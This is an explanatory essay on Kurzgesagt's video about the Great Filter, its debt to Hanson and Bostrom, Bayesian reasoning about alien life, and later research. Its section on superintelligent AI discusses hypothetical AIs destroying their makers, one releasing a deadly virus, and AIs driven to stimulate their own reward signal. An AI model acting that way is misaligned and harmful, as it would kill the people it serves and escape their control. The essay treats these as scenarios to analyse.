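# Kurzgesagt's 2018 video "Why Alien Life Would be our Doom": its argument, its sources and its influence

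## What the video says and where its argument comes from

*Why Alien Life Would be our Doom – The Great Filter* is an animated video of about eight minutes from the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell. It appeared around 1 February 2018, when Boing Boing shared it in the blog post *Why alien life would be our doom* (2018). It argues that discovering life elsewhere would be terrible news, because it would suggest that whatever keeps civilizations from spreading through the galaxy still lies ahead of us. The economist Robin Hanson worked out this argument in the 1990s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it for a magazine audience in 2008.

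Kurzgesagt (German for "in a nutshell") is a Munich animation studio that Philipp Dettmer founded in 2013. The studio's *A little about us* says it began as a passion project out of university. Its *Our video process* says that staff begin each video with books and research papers, consult experts, and then prepare a sheet of sources. The main English channel had fewer than 10 million subscribers in 2018 and has about 25.8 million today.

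The video builds on the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" over lunch with colleagues in 1950. The Milky Way holds on the order of 100 billion stars. Many have planets, and many are much older than the Sun. The galaxy seems old and large enough to have produced many visible civilizations, yet we see none.

Hanson calls the missing explanation the Great Filter, meaning whatever makes dead matter extremely unlikely to lead to a civilization that spreads through space. Some of that improbability may lie in steps our ancestors have already taken, such as the origin of life, and this part is called the past filter. The future filter is the part that lies in steps still ahead of us. A large future filter would most likely mean a large existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

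### From the NASA announcement to the empty planets

The narrator opens by asking viewers to imagine that NASA has found aliens: bacteria on Mars, strange fish in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, and ancient ruins on Saturn's moon Titan. The narrator says this would be "horrible news" because it could mean that humanity's end is almost certain and perhaps close.

To explain why, Kurzgesagt pictures the development of life as a flight of stairs. On the first step, nonliving chemicals form patterns that copy themselves and can evolve. Early life then becomes more complex and uses energy more efficiently. Cells combine into multicellular bodies, and some species evolves a big brain, then develops tools, culture and shared knowledge. That species comes to dominate its planet and makes its first attempts to leave, which is where humans are now. The later steps are extrapolation, in which the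 species settles its solar system, reaches other stars and becomes a galaxy-wide civilization.

The narrator expects civilizations to advance that far because life as we know it fills every niche it can, and planets have limited room and limited lifespans. A species driven enough to take over its planet will probably not stop there. The narrator says this is "very likely" a universal principle for civilizations.

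The narrator then says that the Milky Way has up to 500 billion planets, at least 10 billion of them Earth-like and many of those billions of years older than Earth, but zero galactic civilizations. From this the narrator concludes that something must be stopping living things from climbing "beyond the step we're on right now". This is a slip, because an empty galaxy implies only that something stops life at some step, and within a minute the narrator turns to barriers at earlier steps. The definition of the Great Filter that follows also favors later barriers. It describes a challenge or danger that "eliminates almost every species that encounters it", which fits a nuclear war well but the origin of life badly, since no species exist before life begins.

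Kurzgesagt then sets out two scenarios. In the first, the filter is behind us and we are the first to get this far. The narrator suggests three steps that might be the filter. One is the origin of life, on which there is no scientific consensus. Another is the complex cell, which arose when a primitive hunter cell swallowed another cell and, instead of digesting it, gave it shelter and resources in return for a great deal of extra energy. Every animal descends from that union, which as far as we know happened only once, so the galaxy may contain billions of planets with nothing but bacteria. The last is intelligence. Big brains are fragile and use enormous amounts of energy, and even with them modern humans needed 200,000 years to get from sharp sticks to civilization.

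In the second scenario the filter is ahead of us, and the narrator says, "Plenty of others died already." Kurzgesagt argues that such a filter must have destroyed most or all advanced civilizations over billions of years. A disaster that killed most people, or set the survivors back thousands of years, would not count, because a species that recovers, even a million years later, can still fill the galaxy. The narrator suggests that a species that takes control of its planet may already be on the way to destroying itself, through some technology or by ruining its atmosphere.

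The video closes its argument by returning to the NASA announcement. The more common and complex life turns out to be, the more likely it is that a filter lies ahead of us. The best case is therefore a sterile Mars, a lifeless Europa and a galaxy of "empty oceans hugging dead continents", with billions of new homes for humans. An advertisement for the learning website Brilliant follows, built around a quiz on where planets can have liquid water.

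### Hanson's essay and Bostrom's article

Most of this reasoning was in print two decades earlier. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, started from one observation, that nothing we can see in space looks colonized. The essay carries the date 15 September 1998 at its head and 15 September 1996 at its foot, a trace of its earlier drafts. Its list of steps runs as follows:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
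2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-cell life
4. Complex single-cell life
5. Reproduction by sex
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Big-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A "colonization explosion"

The steps in Kurzgesagt's staircase are in the same order as Hanson's, but omit the star system and sexual reproduction. Hanson also makes the video's claim that life spreads wherever it can, under the heading "Life Will Colonize".

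Hanson then compares two plausible accounts. Biologists can plausibly account for each past step without making any of them look especially improbable, and technological optimists have an equally plausible account of how humans will one day reach the stars. If both were right, the sky should be full of alien colonies. At least one account must therefore be wrong, and the easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects. So evidence of extraterrestrials is, in Hanson's words, "likely bad (though valuable) news".

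Hanson showed how a series of unlikely steps might produce the enormous improbability that the argument requires. Hanson's rough count starts with the right kind of planet, continues through nine difficult biological steps, and ends with humanity's own survival. If each of these eleven steps cuts the odds by a factor of a hundred, the chance of passing them all is one in 100^11, or 10^22, which is about one success for all the stars in the visible universe. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence, which is a more optimistic guess than the video's title suggests.

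Bostrom, whom Hanson thanks as a reader of his essay, brought the argument to a wider public in MIT Technology Review. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) borrowed the term Great Filter, credited Hanson for it in a note, and described Hanson's argument as similar. He added that, for this reason, he hoped the Mars probes would find nothing. Kurzgesagt's script follows Bostrom's version closely, in places almost word for word.

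| | Bostrom | Kurzgesagt's script |
|---|---|---|
| Simple life | Bacteria or algae: "bad news" | "Bacteria would be bad" |
| More advanced finds | Remains like a trilobite's or a small mammal's: "very bad news" | Small animals "worse", intelligent life "alarming", alien ruins "horrible" |
| What to hope for | A "completely sterile" Mars, and a dead Europa | A "sterile" Mars, and a Europa "devoid of life" |
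| A collapse followed by recovery | A thousand years is "a sneeze" | Millions of years are "just the blink of an eye" |
| Fatal technology: who finds it | "virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations" | "virtually everybody" |
| Fatal technology: what happens next | "its discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster" | "its discovery leads almost universally to an existential disaster" |

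The last row is the strongest evidence because its phrase is distinctive, while a scriptwriter could have found the hope for a dead Mars in many places. The phrase was in circulation from the beginning. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi*, a blog notice from April 2008, quotes the passage in slightly different wording but with the same final clause. The two lists of dangerous technologies also overlap heavily. Kurzgesagt's writers almost certainly worked from Bostrom's article or from something that quoted it.

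Kurzgesagt extends Bostrom's ranking, which stops at fossils of vertebrate-like creatures, to include intelligent life and ruins. The two also treat intelligence differently. Bostrom looks for steps that happened only once and took a very long time even once their prerequisites were in place. The complex cell meets both criteria, having taken some 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones. The move from earlier hominids to *Homo sapiens* was quick by geological standards, so Bostrom rates it a relatively weak candidate. Kurzgesagt's case for intelligence as a filter is closer to that of Hanson, who cites biologists' observation that substantial tool use like ours has evolved only once.

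### What Kurzgesagt left out

Bostrom considers the possibility that aliens exist and keep out of sight, perhaps watching us like animals in a zoo. He sees no way to rule this out but sets it aside as less plausible than the alternatives. Hanson objects that hiding across a galaxy would take remarkable coordination, including some way to punish any dissenter who sent a signal. Kurzgesagt's narrator skips this possibility and moves straight from "there's nothing" to the filter.

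The video also weakens its claim about expansion by leaving out part of Bostrom's argument. It suggests that driven species in general will keep spreading, but a viewer can easily imagine one that prefers to stay home. Bostrom's argument requires only one civilization to expand, because its descendants would fill the galaxy even if a thousand others stayed home. This would be quick on a cosmic scale. Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes could reach every planet in the Milky Way within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in perhaps twenty million at a hundredth.

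The video also leaves out the observation selection effect, the bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers have evolved. Bostrom uses it to answer the objection that intelligent life must arise easily because it arose on the one planet we have studied closely. He compares the hypothesis that intelligent life appears on a large share of suitable planets with the hypothesis that it appears on one in a million billion. Under either hypothesis, anyone who asks how easily intelligent life arises will be living on a planet where it did, so Earth's history is not evidence for one over the other. For the same reason, bacteria on Mars would be informative in a way that bacteria on Earth are not, provided that they arose independently, a condition that Bostrom states and Kurzgesagt omits.

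The video also covers a narrower range of existential risks than Bostrom does. Every specific disaster the narrator describes is a form of physical destruction, while Bostrom's list also includes a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, secured against revolution by surveillance and mind control. People would go on living under it, perhaps for a very long time, but they might never spread into space, and to a distant astronomer the result would look the same as extinction.

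The video's biggest simplification is that it places the filter either behind us or ahead of us. Hanson and Bostrom treat the filter as a total improbability that can be spread over many steps, and Bostrom says it may lie both behind us and ahead of us. In Hanson's eleven-step calculation, ten steps are in the past, but humanity still has only about a one percent chance of getting through the last. A viewer who takes "behind, or ahead?" literally could conclude that a barren Mars would make us safe, whereas Bostrom says only that it would give some grounds for hope.

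### Credit, and the videos of 2015

The narration never mentions Hanson, Bostrom or the term "Fermi paradox". It is unclear whether viewers in February 2018 could find the two names in a source list. Clearer Thinking (2019) noted that Kurzgesagt presented sources and further reading alongside each video. But in *Can You Trust Kurzgesagt?*, a video from the same year transcribed by VoiceTube, the studio said it was still adding them to its older videos. Kurzgesagt later made a video about a 2021 model of fast-expanding civilizations that Hanson developed with three co-authors. A discussion thread, *Kurzgesagt on Grabby Aliens*, links to that video's full source list.

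Earlier Kurzgesagt videos had covered some of what the 2018 video leaves out. TheTVDB's *All Seasons*, an episode guide, lists two on the Fermi paradox, from 6 May and 4 June 2015. The blurb for the second includes the questions of whether the aliens live inside computers or whether we are too primitive to understand their motives. The first, which the Australian Academy of Science hosts with a transcript as *Where are all the aliens?*, names the paradox and supports it with the claim that humans could colonize the galaxy in two million years using ships that could sustain a population for a thousand years.

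The narrator of the earlier video gives 20 billion Sun-like stars, a fifth of them with an Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone. That makes 4 billion such planets, compared with 10 billion in the 2018 video. The difference has little effect on the argument, because zero successes among 4 billion planets already suggest that each planet's odds are worse than roughly one in 4 billion. Using 10 billion makes the filter only two and a half times stronger.

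The narrator of the 2015 video also describes multiple filters, some of which we may have passed and some of which may be ahead. A filter ahead of us "would be really, really bad", and the example given is a new device that destroys the planet when someone pushes the button. The narrator never suggests that finding bacteria on Mars would be a reason to fear for humanity. Kurzgesagt added that claim in the 2018 video and put it in the title.

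## Whether finding alien life would be bad news

Finding life elsewhere would only change how likely we should think a future filter is; it would not cause a disaster on Earth. Bayes' theorem gives the size of that change. We multiply each hypothesis's probability before the discovery (its prior) by the probability of the discovery if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

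### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose there is only one filter, with a 40% chance that it is the origin of life, a 40% chance that it is a later step in our past, such as the evolution of complex cells, and a 20% chance that it is still ahead of us. If the filter is the origin of life, the chance that life also began independently on Mars is practically zero. In the other two cases, assume that chance is 10%.

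Suppose a rover now finds life on Mars that arose independently. That rules out the origin of life as the filter, because 40% × 0 = 0. A later step in our past has a weight of 40% × 10% = 4%, and a future filter has a weight of 20% × 10% = 2%. The probability that the filter is in our future is therefore 2/6, or 33%.

| | Origin of life | Later past step | Ahead of us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 40% | 40% | 20% |
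| Independent life on Mars | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Sterile Mars | 43% | 38% | 19% |

A sterile Mars is only slightly good news, because in this example Mars would probably be sterile even if life started easily. The initial probability given to a future filter matters much more. Someone who starts at 1%, and splits the rest equally between the two past cases, should rise to only 2% after life is found. Finding bacteria alone would therefore leave our end far from "almost certain", the possibility that Kurzgesagt's narrator raises.

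Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, examined the same question more generally. They write N for the number of planets that might support life, p for the chance that one of them produces a civilization like ours, and q for the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. The fact that we see no other civilizations implies that N × p × q is not very large. Finding alien life would suggest that p is not tiny, which seems to imply a lower q. But in their Bayesian analysis, whether the discovery lowered q depended critically on the prior.

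*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) ranks discoveries much as Bostrom does, because finding more advanced life would rule out more of the past steps as the filter. In the example, if a fossil animal on Mars ruled out the origin of life and removed nine-tenths of the probability we had placed on later past steps, the chance of a filter ahead would rise from 20% to 83%, or from 1% to 17% for the optimist. Alien ruins would rule out almost all the past steps.

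All of this assumes that the life arose independently of ours. Rocks blasted off one planet by an impact can land on another, and they may carry microbes. Hanson notes that if life began once and spread between Earth and Mars this way, we would learn little from finding it on Mars. He adds that if life came here from outside the solar system, that could even be good news, because it would allow perhaps ten billion extra years for difficult steps before Earth existed and so leave room for a larger past filter.

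Like the video, the example puts the filter either entirely behind us or entirely ahead. In his blog post *Beware future filters*, Hanson points out that even if only a tenth of the filter, measured logarithmically, remains ahead, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonization. His rough count of steps gives a filter of one in 10^22, and a tenth of that exponent is 2.2, which leaves odds of about one in 160.

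### Does the empty sky need a filter?

The argument starts from the surprise of an empty galaxy, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we should not be surprised. Their target is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The term fl is the fraction of those habitable planets that develop life, fi is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how long a civilization stays detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each term, which makes the product look far more certain than it is.

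Using averages for uncertain factors can make an empty galaxy seem far less likely than it is. In a toy example, nine factors are multiplied to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^-44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

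Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real factors. The least certain is the origin of life, where they argue that our uncertainty spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. Their average for N was 27 million civilizations, but the median was 0.32, and they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%. Taking the silence into account raised that chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they used. It also lowered their estimate of how often life begins by up to 37 orders of magnitude, while their median for how long civilizations last fell by at most a factor of about two. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

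This is a strong reply to anyone who finds the empty sky frightening today, but a weaker one to the claim about Mars, because the result depends on how little we know about the past steps. They say the conclusion could change if our uncertainty about those steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would remove much of that uncertainty, though perhaps not all. Their fl stands for life that can evolve much further, so a Martian microbe with a more primitive genetic system than ours would leave part of the question open.

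Others accept that civilizations may be common and look for reasons we don't see them. Interstellar travel may be too slow or too costly. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth cannot last, so no civilization expands long enough to fill the galaxy. Bostrom again replies that one exception would be enough, and adds that a civilization that prefers to stay at home has fifty thousand years, or far longer, to change its mind. Hanson agrees and gives the example of imperial China, which turned away from exploration while competing peoples in Europe took it up.

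That reply works well against explanations based on taste or culture, which would have to hold for every civilization, but not against a physical barrier that stops everyone. Hanson accepts this and mentions that interstellar space may be much harsher than we realize. In that case humanity would have a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system. A filter ahead of us therefore need not kill anyone, so the 33% in the example is not the probability of extinction.

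The reply also works only if we would notice the exception. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that self-directed machines might spread through space while giving off very little that our telescopes could detect. Hanson expected competition to push colonists into using most of the resources they reach, which should change how stars and galaxies look. Searches have found no sign of this on the largest scale. One survey of 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, but this does not rule out civilizations that use less.

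### Grabby aliens

Hanson has since developed a model in which expanding civilizations exist but we have not met them yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call these civilizations "grabby" in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. The model has three adjustable numbers: how often such civilizations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of their appearing rises with time.

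The model is meant to explain why humans have arrived so early. Many stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, and if life can arise around them, most civilizations should appear long after today. But once grabby aliens have filled the universe, no new civilization can appear in an empty region, so any civilization that finds itself in one must have come early.

The same reasoning explains why we see no grabby civilizations. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them. In most cases where we could have seen them, they would already have reached us, and we would never have evolved. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe, that they arise about once per million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to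 2 billion years.

The model can also be used to estimate how bad it would be to find ancient ruins on Titan, one of the video's imaginary discoveries. If quiet civilizations, which never expand, are common enough for us to expect even one other in the whole history of our galaxy, then fewer than about one in 10,000 of them can ever turn grabby. The ruins would suggest that our own descendants' odds of turning grabby are of that order, although some of the civilizations that failed to do so might have chosen to stay small.

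### Reasoning from our own existence

Katja Grace thinks we already have reason to expect a future filter, even though we haven't found alien life. She set out the argument in a blog post, *SIA doomsday* (2010), while writing an honours thesis on the subject. It uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which we should favor possible worlds in proportion to the number of people in them who could be us.

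Hanson explains the idea in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. In one world the filter comes before life, in another before intelligence, and in the last before space colonization. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the last. Of the five planets where we might be living, three are in the last world, so the probability that the filter is ahead of us rises from one-third to three-fifths. Hanson wrote that the argument drastically increased his estimate of existential risk.

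A future filter could realistically allow a billion times as many civilizations to reach our stage as a past one would. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would then multiply the odds of a future filter by a billion, so even an optimist who had given it a 1% chance would become almost certain of it. Finding bacteria on Mars would barely raise that probability, because we would already have strong reason to expect a future filter.

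There are good reasons to distrust SIA. Given two otherwise equal theories of the universe, it makes the one with a trillion times more observers a trillion times more likely, without any astronomical evidence. It may also undercut its own conclusion, because if expanding civilizations ran vast numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA would favor worlds where expansion succeeds. *SIA won't doom you*, whose writer had at first found no flaw in Grace's argument, objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and any argument about the filter depends on that.

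Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA with two rival principles and finds that all three imply a greater risk of extinction than we would otherwise expect. One of the rivals, the self-sampling assumption, gives different results under some conditions. The conclusion therefore depends less on SIA, and someone who rejects all three principles can still use the ordinary Bayesian example.

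### How hard were the steps behind us?

How worrying the silence is depends largely on how improbable our past was. An example in Hanson's 1998 essay shows why the fossil record is an unreliable guide to this. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, and the astronomer Carl Sagan took this kind of speed as a sign that life starts easily.

You have one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten digits on each dial, so the expected times to open them run from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours. You will almost certainly fail. But consider only the rare attempts in which all five locks open in time:

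| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, yet successful attempts take about equally long on both. If a lock usually takes much longer than an hour to open, the chance of opening it is about the same in every minute of that hour. Making the lock harder lowers all of those chances by the same proportion, so success becomes rarer but tends to occur at the same times.

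Biologists and astronomers use the term "hard steps" for evolutionary transitions of this kind, which are so improbable that they would usually not happen in the time a planet stays habitable. We can only look back from a planet where all of them happened. A step that took a billion years was probably not easy, but we cannot tell from the delay whether it would take ten billion years or ten trillion on average. A step that happened quickly may have been a hard one that happened early by luck, because the times vary widely around the average. The early start of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence that life is common.

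The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the hard-steps model in 1983 to explain why humans evolved late in the period during which Earth can support complex life, with perhaps a billion years left. If evolution needed only a small part of that period, we would probably have appeared much sooner. But if it usually needs far longer than the whole period, intelligent life will evolve on only a few planets, and it will tend to appear late on those.

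In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may be no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the complex cell, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main evidence that these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But a step can also look unique because rival lineages died out without leaving a trace, or because the first success took all the available space and prevented a second.

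One of their examples is an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Biologists had long thought that complex cells gained the ability to photosynthesize only once, when the ancestor of plants and algae took in a bacterium. *Paulinella* did it separately about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species are known. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have found out.

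Mills and colleagues also suggest a different explanation for our late arrival, that Earth was unsuitable for humans for most of its history. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and Earth's air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. On this view, evolution proceeded more or less as soon as conditions allowed. They say they have not disproved the hard-steps model, and they propose testing it on planets around other stars. If they are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets.

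They present their work as a challenge to the Great Filter, and add that most researchers who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because the search has covered so little. But for anyone who accepts that the galaxy is empty, the challenge makes the outlook worse. If the biological steps were easy, the filter must be somewhere else. It could still be in our past, for example if few planets start out with the right size and chemistry to build up oxygen, but otherwise it is ahead of us.

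### The possible signs of life announced in 2025

Two possible signs of alien life announced in 2025 brought the question closer to a test, though neither had been confirmed by late 2026. One is in a rock that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in 2024 in an ancient river valley at Jezero Crater on Mars. In September 2025 the planetary scientist Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the rock contains organic carbon and small spots rich in two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. On Earth, microbes often produce these minerals as they feed on organic matter. Chemistry without life can produce them too, so the team called the find a potential biosignature, meaning a trace that life may have left. Laboratories on Earth could examine the sample far more closely than the rover can, but it is still on Mars, and no mission to fetch it has launched.

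If microbes did make the spots, scientists would still have to find out whether those microbes were related to us, which they could not do from the minerals alone. Until then, the discovery would justify only part of the rise from 20% to 33% in the example.

The other claim concerns K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away with more than eight times the mass of Earth. In April 2025 the astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues announced that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas in its atmosphere. On Earth, these gases come mostly from marine microbes. The signal was three sigma, which corresponds to about a 0.3% probability of arising by chance. Scientists usually require five sigma for a discovery. Other astronomers reanalyzed the data and found no convincing evidence of either gas. Astronomers have also detected dimethyl sulfide in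 a comet, so it can form without life.

Confirmed life on K2-18b would be stronger evidence than confirmed life on Mars that life can start under a wide range of conditions. K2-18b is so far away that its life would almost certainly have begun independently of ours, and the planet is very unlike Earth. The discovery would still give us no information about how often microbial life leads to animals or civilizations.

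## Technology as the cause of extinction

According to Kurzgesagt's narrator, a technology could be the filter only if nearly every civilization discovers it and the discovery nearly always ends in an existential disaster. The conditions are this strict because the galaxy has had so many chances to produce a civilization that spreads. If a million civilizations had reached our stage and some disaster had destroyed 99% of them, 10,000 would remain, and any one of those could fill the galaxy.

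### Roadblocks

The narrator calls any disaster a species can recover from, even after a million years, "just a roadblock". Bostrom makes the same point with the fall of Rome and of the Maya. A species on a much older planet could see its civilizations collapse a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. He rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they strike at random, so some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them and could go on to colonize the universe.

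Even human extinction might be only a temporary setback for intelligent life on Earth. In his later blog post *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that Earth should stay habitable for roughly another 1.5 billion years, while multicellular life became conspicuous in the fossil record only about half a billion years ago. If we died out and other animals survived, another species would have time to evolve big brains and try again.

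That assumes the replacement species would not have to repeat a hard step. Hanson thinks there has probably been no hard step in the last half billion years, although his 1998 essay allowed for a recent one, such as the capacity for language. If language was a hard step, killing all the humans would be enough.

### The dangers on the video's list

Nuclear weapons come close to meeting the first half of the test, since uranium splits the same way everywhere. They fall much further short of the second half, since humans have had them since 1945 without fighting a full-scale nuclear war. Such a war would also have to leave no survivors able to rebuild, and Hanson adds that it would probably have to happen before the species spread across its solar system.

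Runaway nanotechnology means microscopic machines that make copies of themselves from whatever matter they find. Nobody knows whether any civilization can build them, let alone whether almost every civilization would. If they consumed all the life on a planet, no survivors would be left to rebuild. But we would be able to see machines that went on to consume other solar systems, so only machines that never left their own could explain why we see no sign of aliens.

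Any species with advanced biology could presumably learn to engineer a pathogen. But a germ lethal to one species usually spares most others, so the planet's other animals would survive, and another civilization would have a long time to evolve. To cause extinction, the germ would also have to reach every isolated group of the species, on every planet where this happened.

An experiment that ignites the atmosphere fits the test best in principle. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so every civilization might try the same experiment without warning, and the result could kill everything on the planet. Manhattan Project physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion could not start a self-sustaining reaction in the air, so this example is almost certainly impossible. Some other experiment might be as deadly, but the only evidence for one is that we have found no sign of alien civilizations.

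Finally, the narrator suggests that species competitive enough to take over their planets make those planets uninhabitable "100% of the time". Every civilization would face this danger, because taking over the planet causes it. But planets differ in their fuels, oceans and air, and one species that changed course in time would disprove the rule. Bostrom also counts ecological collapse among the setbacks from which a species could recover, so the damage would have to be permanent, as it would be if a runaway greenhouse effect boiled away the oceans.

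None of these dangers would clearly destroy nearly every civilization, but that does not make them small. Suppose that nuclear war destroys half of all civilizations at our stage. We would have an even chance of being destroyed, but the war would explain almost nothing about why we see no aliens, because the other half would still be free to spread. The video's list of dangers answers only the question of what could destroy nearly every civilization, which is separate from whether something could destroy ours.

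### Superintelligent AI

The video devotes one sentence to AI, in which a superintelligent AI destroys its creators "accidentally or purposely". Almost every technological civilization could plausibly develop such an AI, since any civilization with computers has reasons to make them smarter. But even if the AI always destroyed its creators, this would not explain why we see no alien activity, because the AI would outlive them and could spread through space itself. Bostrom includes destructive superintelligence in his list of risks, yet in the same article he expects self-copying probes controlled by AI to colonize the galaxy.

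Katja Grace made this objection in 2010, and Hanson has also made it. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, examines its implications. (UFAI is "unfriendly AI", an AI with goals that are bad for humans.) If the filter is ahead of us, many civilizations have died at about our stage, and if AI had killed them, we should see the AIs. So the more confident we are that the filter is ahead, the less we should expect it to be AI. Someone who is sure that AI is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter is behind us.

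Neither conclusion implies that AI is safe. The post gives the example of a universe where a planet has one chance in 10^100 of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of surviving AI. The sky would be empty because intelligent life almost never arises, but AI would still probably kill us.

One commenter replied that, as with fast-moving grabby aliens, we might never see such an AI coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, it would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind the light that could warn us. Another answered that if such expansion were common, most civilizations with empty skies would have appeared much earlier in the universe's history than ours. Another suggestion was that an AI might have no use for resources outside its own solar system, for example if its only goal was to stimulate its own reward signal. That could be true of some AIs, but to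 explain why we see none expanding, it would have to be true of nearly all of them.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett nevertheless proposes AI as the filter. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so civilizations face superintelligence while they still live on one planet. Even before superintelligence arrives, rivals may give AI control of their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. A superintelligence might later consider its makers a nuisance and release a deadly virus.

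Garrett estimates that civilizations therefore last only 100–200 years after they start communicating by radio. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, a new civilization appears about once a century, so only one or two exist in the galaxy at any time. That would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

It would not explain why nobody has colonized the galaxy. At one civilization per century, 100 million would have arisen in ten billion years, and none of them can have left behind a machine that spread. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel, and he treats the lack of any sign of one as further support for a filter. But only his war scenario destroys the machines, and he gives no reason why a superintelligence that had killed its makers with a virus would then die too.

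A year later he offered a different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived but change so quickly that we have little time to detect them. In his model, a civilization's technology improves exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only between a lower level, Kmin, and an upper level, Kmax, beyond which it uses methods we cannot recognize. The time it stays detectable is:

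τ = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

He assumes that a technology improves a millionfold in that time, which takes about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, the civilization is detectable for about 2,000 years. That falls to 100 years if AI shortens the doubling time to five years, and to about 20 years with a doubling time of one year.

Garrett puts this period into the Drake equation in place of the civilization's lifetime. For values of 100–200 years, the result is again one or two. The failure of radio searches is therefore equally consistent with a galaxy of dead civilizations and a galaxy of thriving ones. The newer explanation also has a weakness, because it requires all the thriving civilizations to avoid building anything large enough for us to notice.

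*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes depopulation as the filter. In this account, the machines that replace the missing workers never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop operating when the species that made them is gone. But a self-copying probe may not need to be conscious, only able to keep working without instructions. Another objection is Hanson's point that the groups that reproduce most end up dominating the future, so a few groups that kept having children could reverse the decline.

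Timing is probably a better basis for an AI filter. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts the crucial threshold at the point where AI can run, repair and extend industry in space without depending on the home planet. The paper's guess is that we are 50–200 years from that point. After that, spreading takes little energy. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours.

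The paper also answers the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. An AI that cared about survival or knowledge would still have reason to send backups to other stars, and expansion would require only some AIs to care about these things.

AI could therefore be the filter if it nearly always destroyed its makers before it could survive without them. That is possible, but almost every civilization would have to die within a fairly short period. Warnings about AI have a more direct basis than the absence of visible aliens. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* summarizes that basis as the claims that AI will greatly surpass us in intelligence and that we don't know how to give it goals that are good for humans.

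### One step out of eleven

The narrator's test is so strict because it requires one danger to account for the whole filter. The filter could instead be partly behind us and partly ahead. In Hanson's eleven-step count, the one step still ahead of us contributes only two of the 22 zeros in 10^22, or 9% of the filter on a logarithmic scale. Even with 91% of the filter behind us, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of getting through that step.

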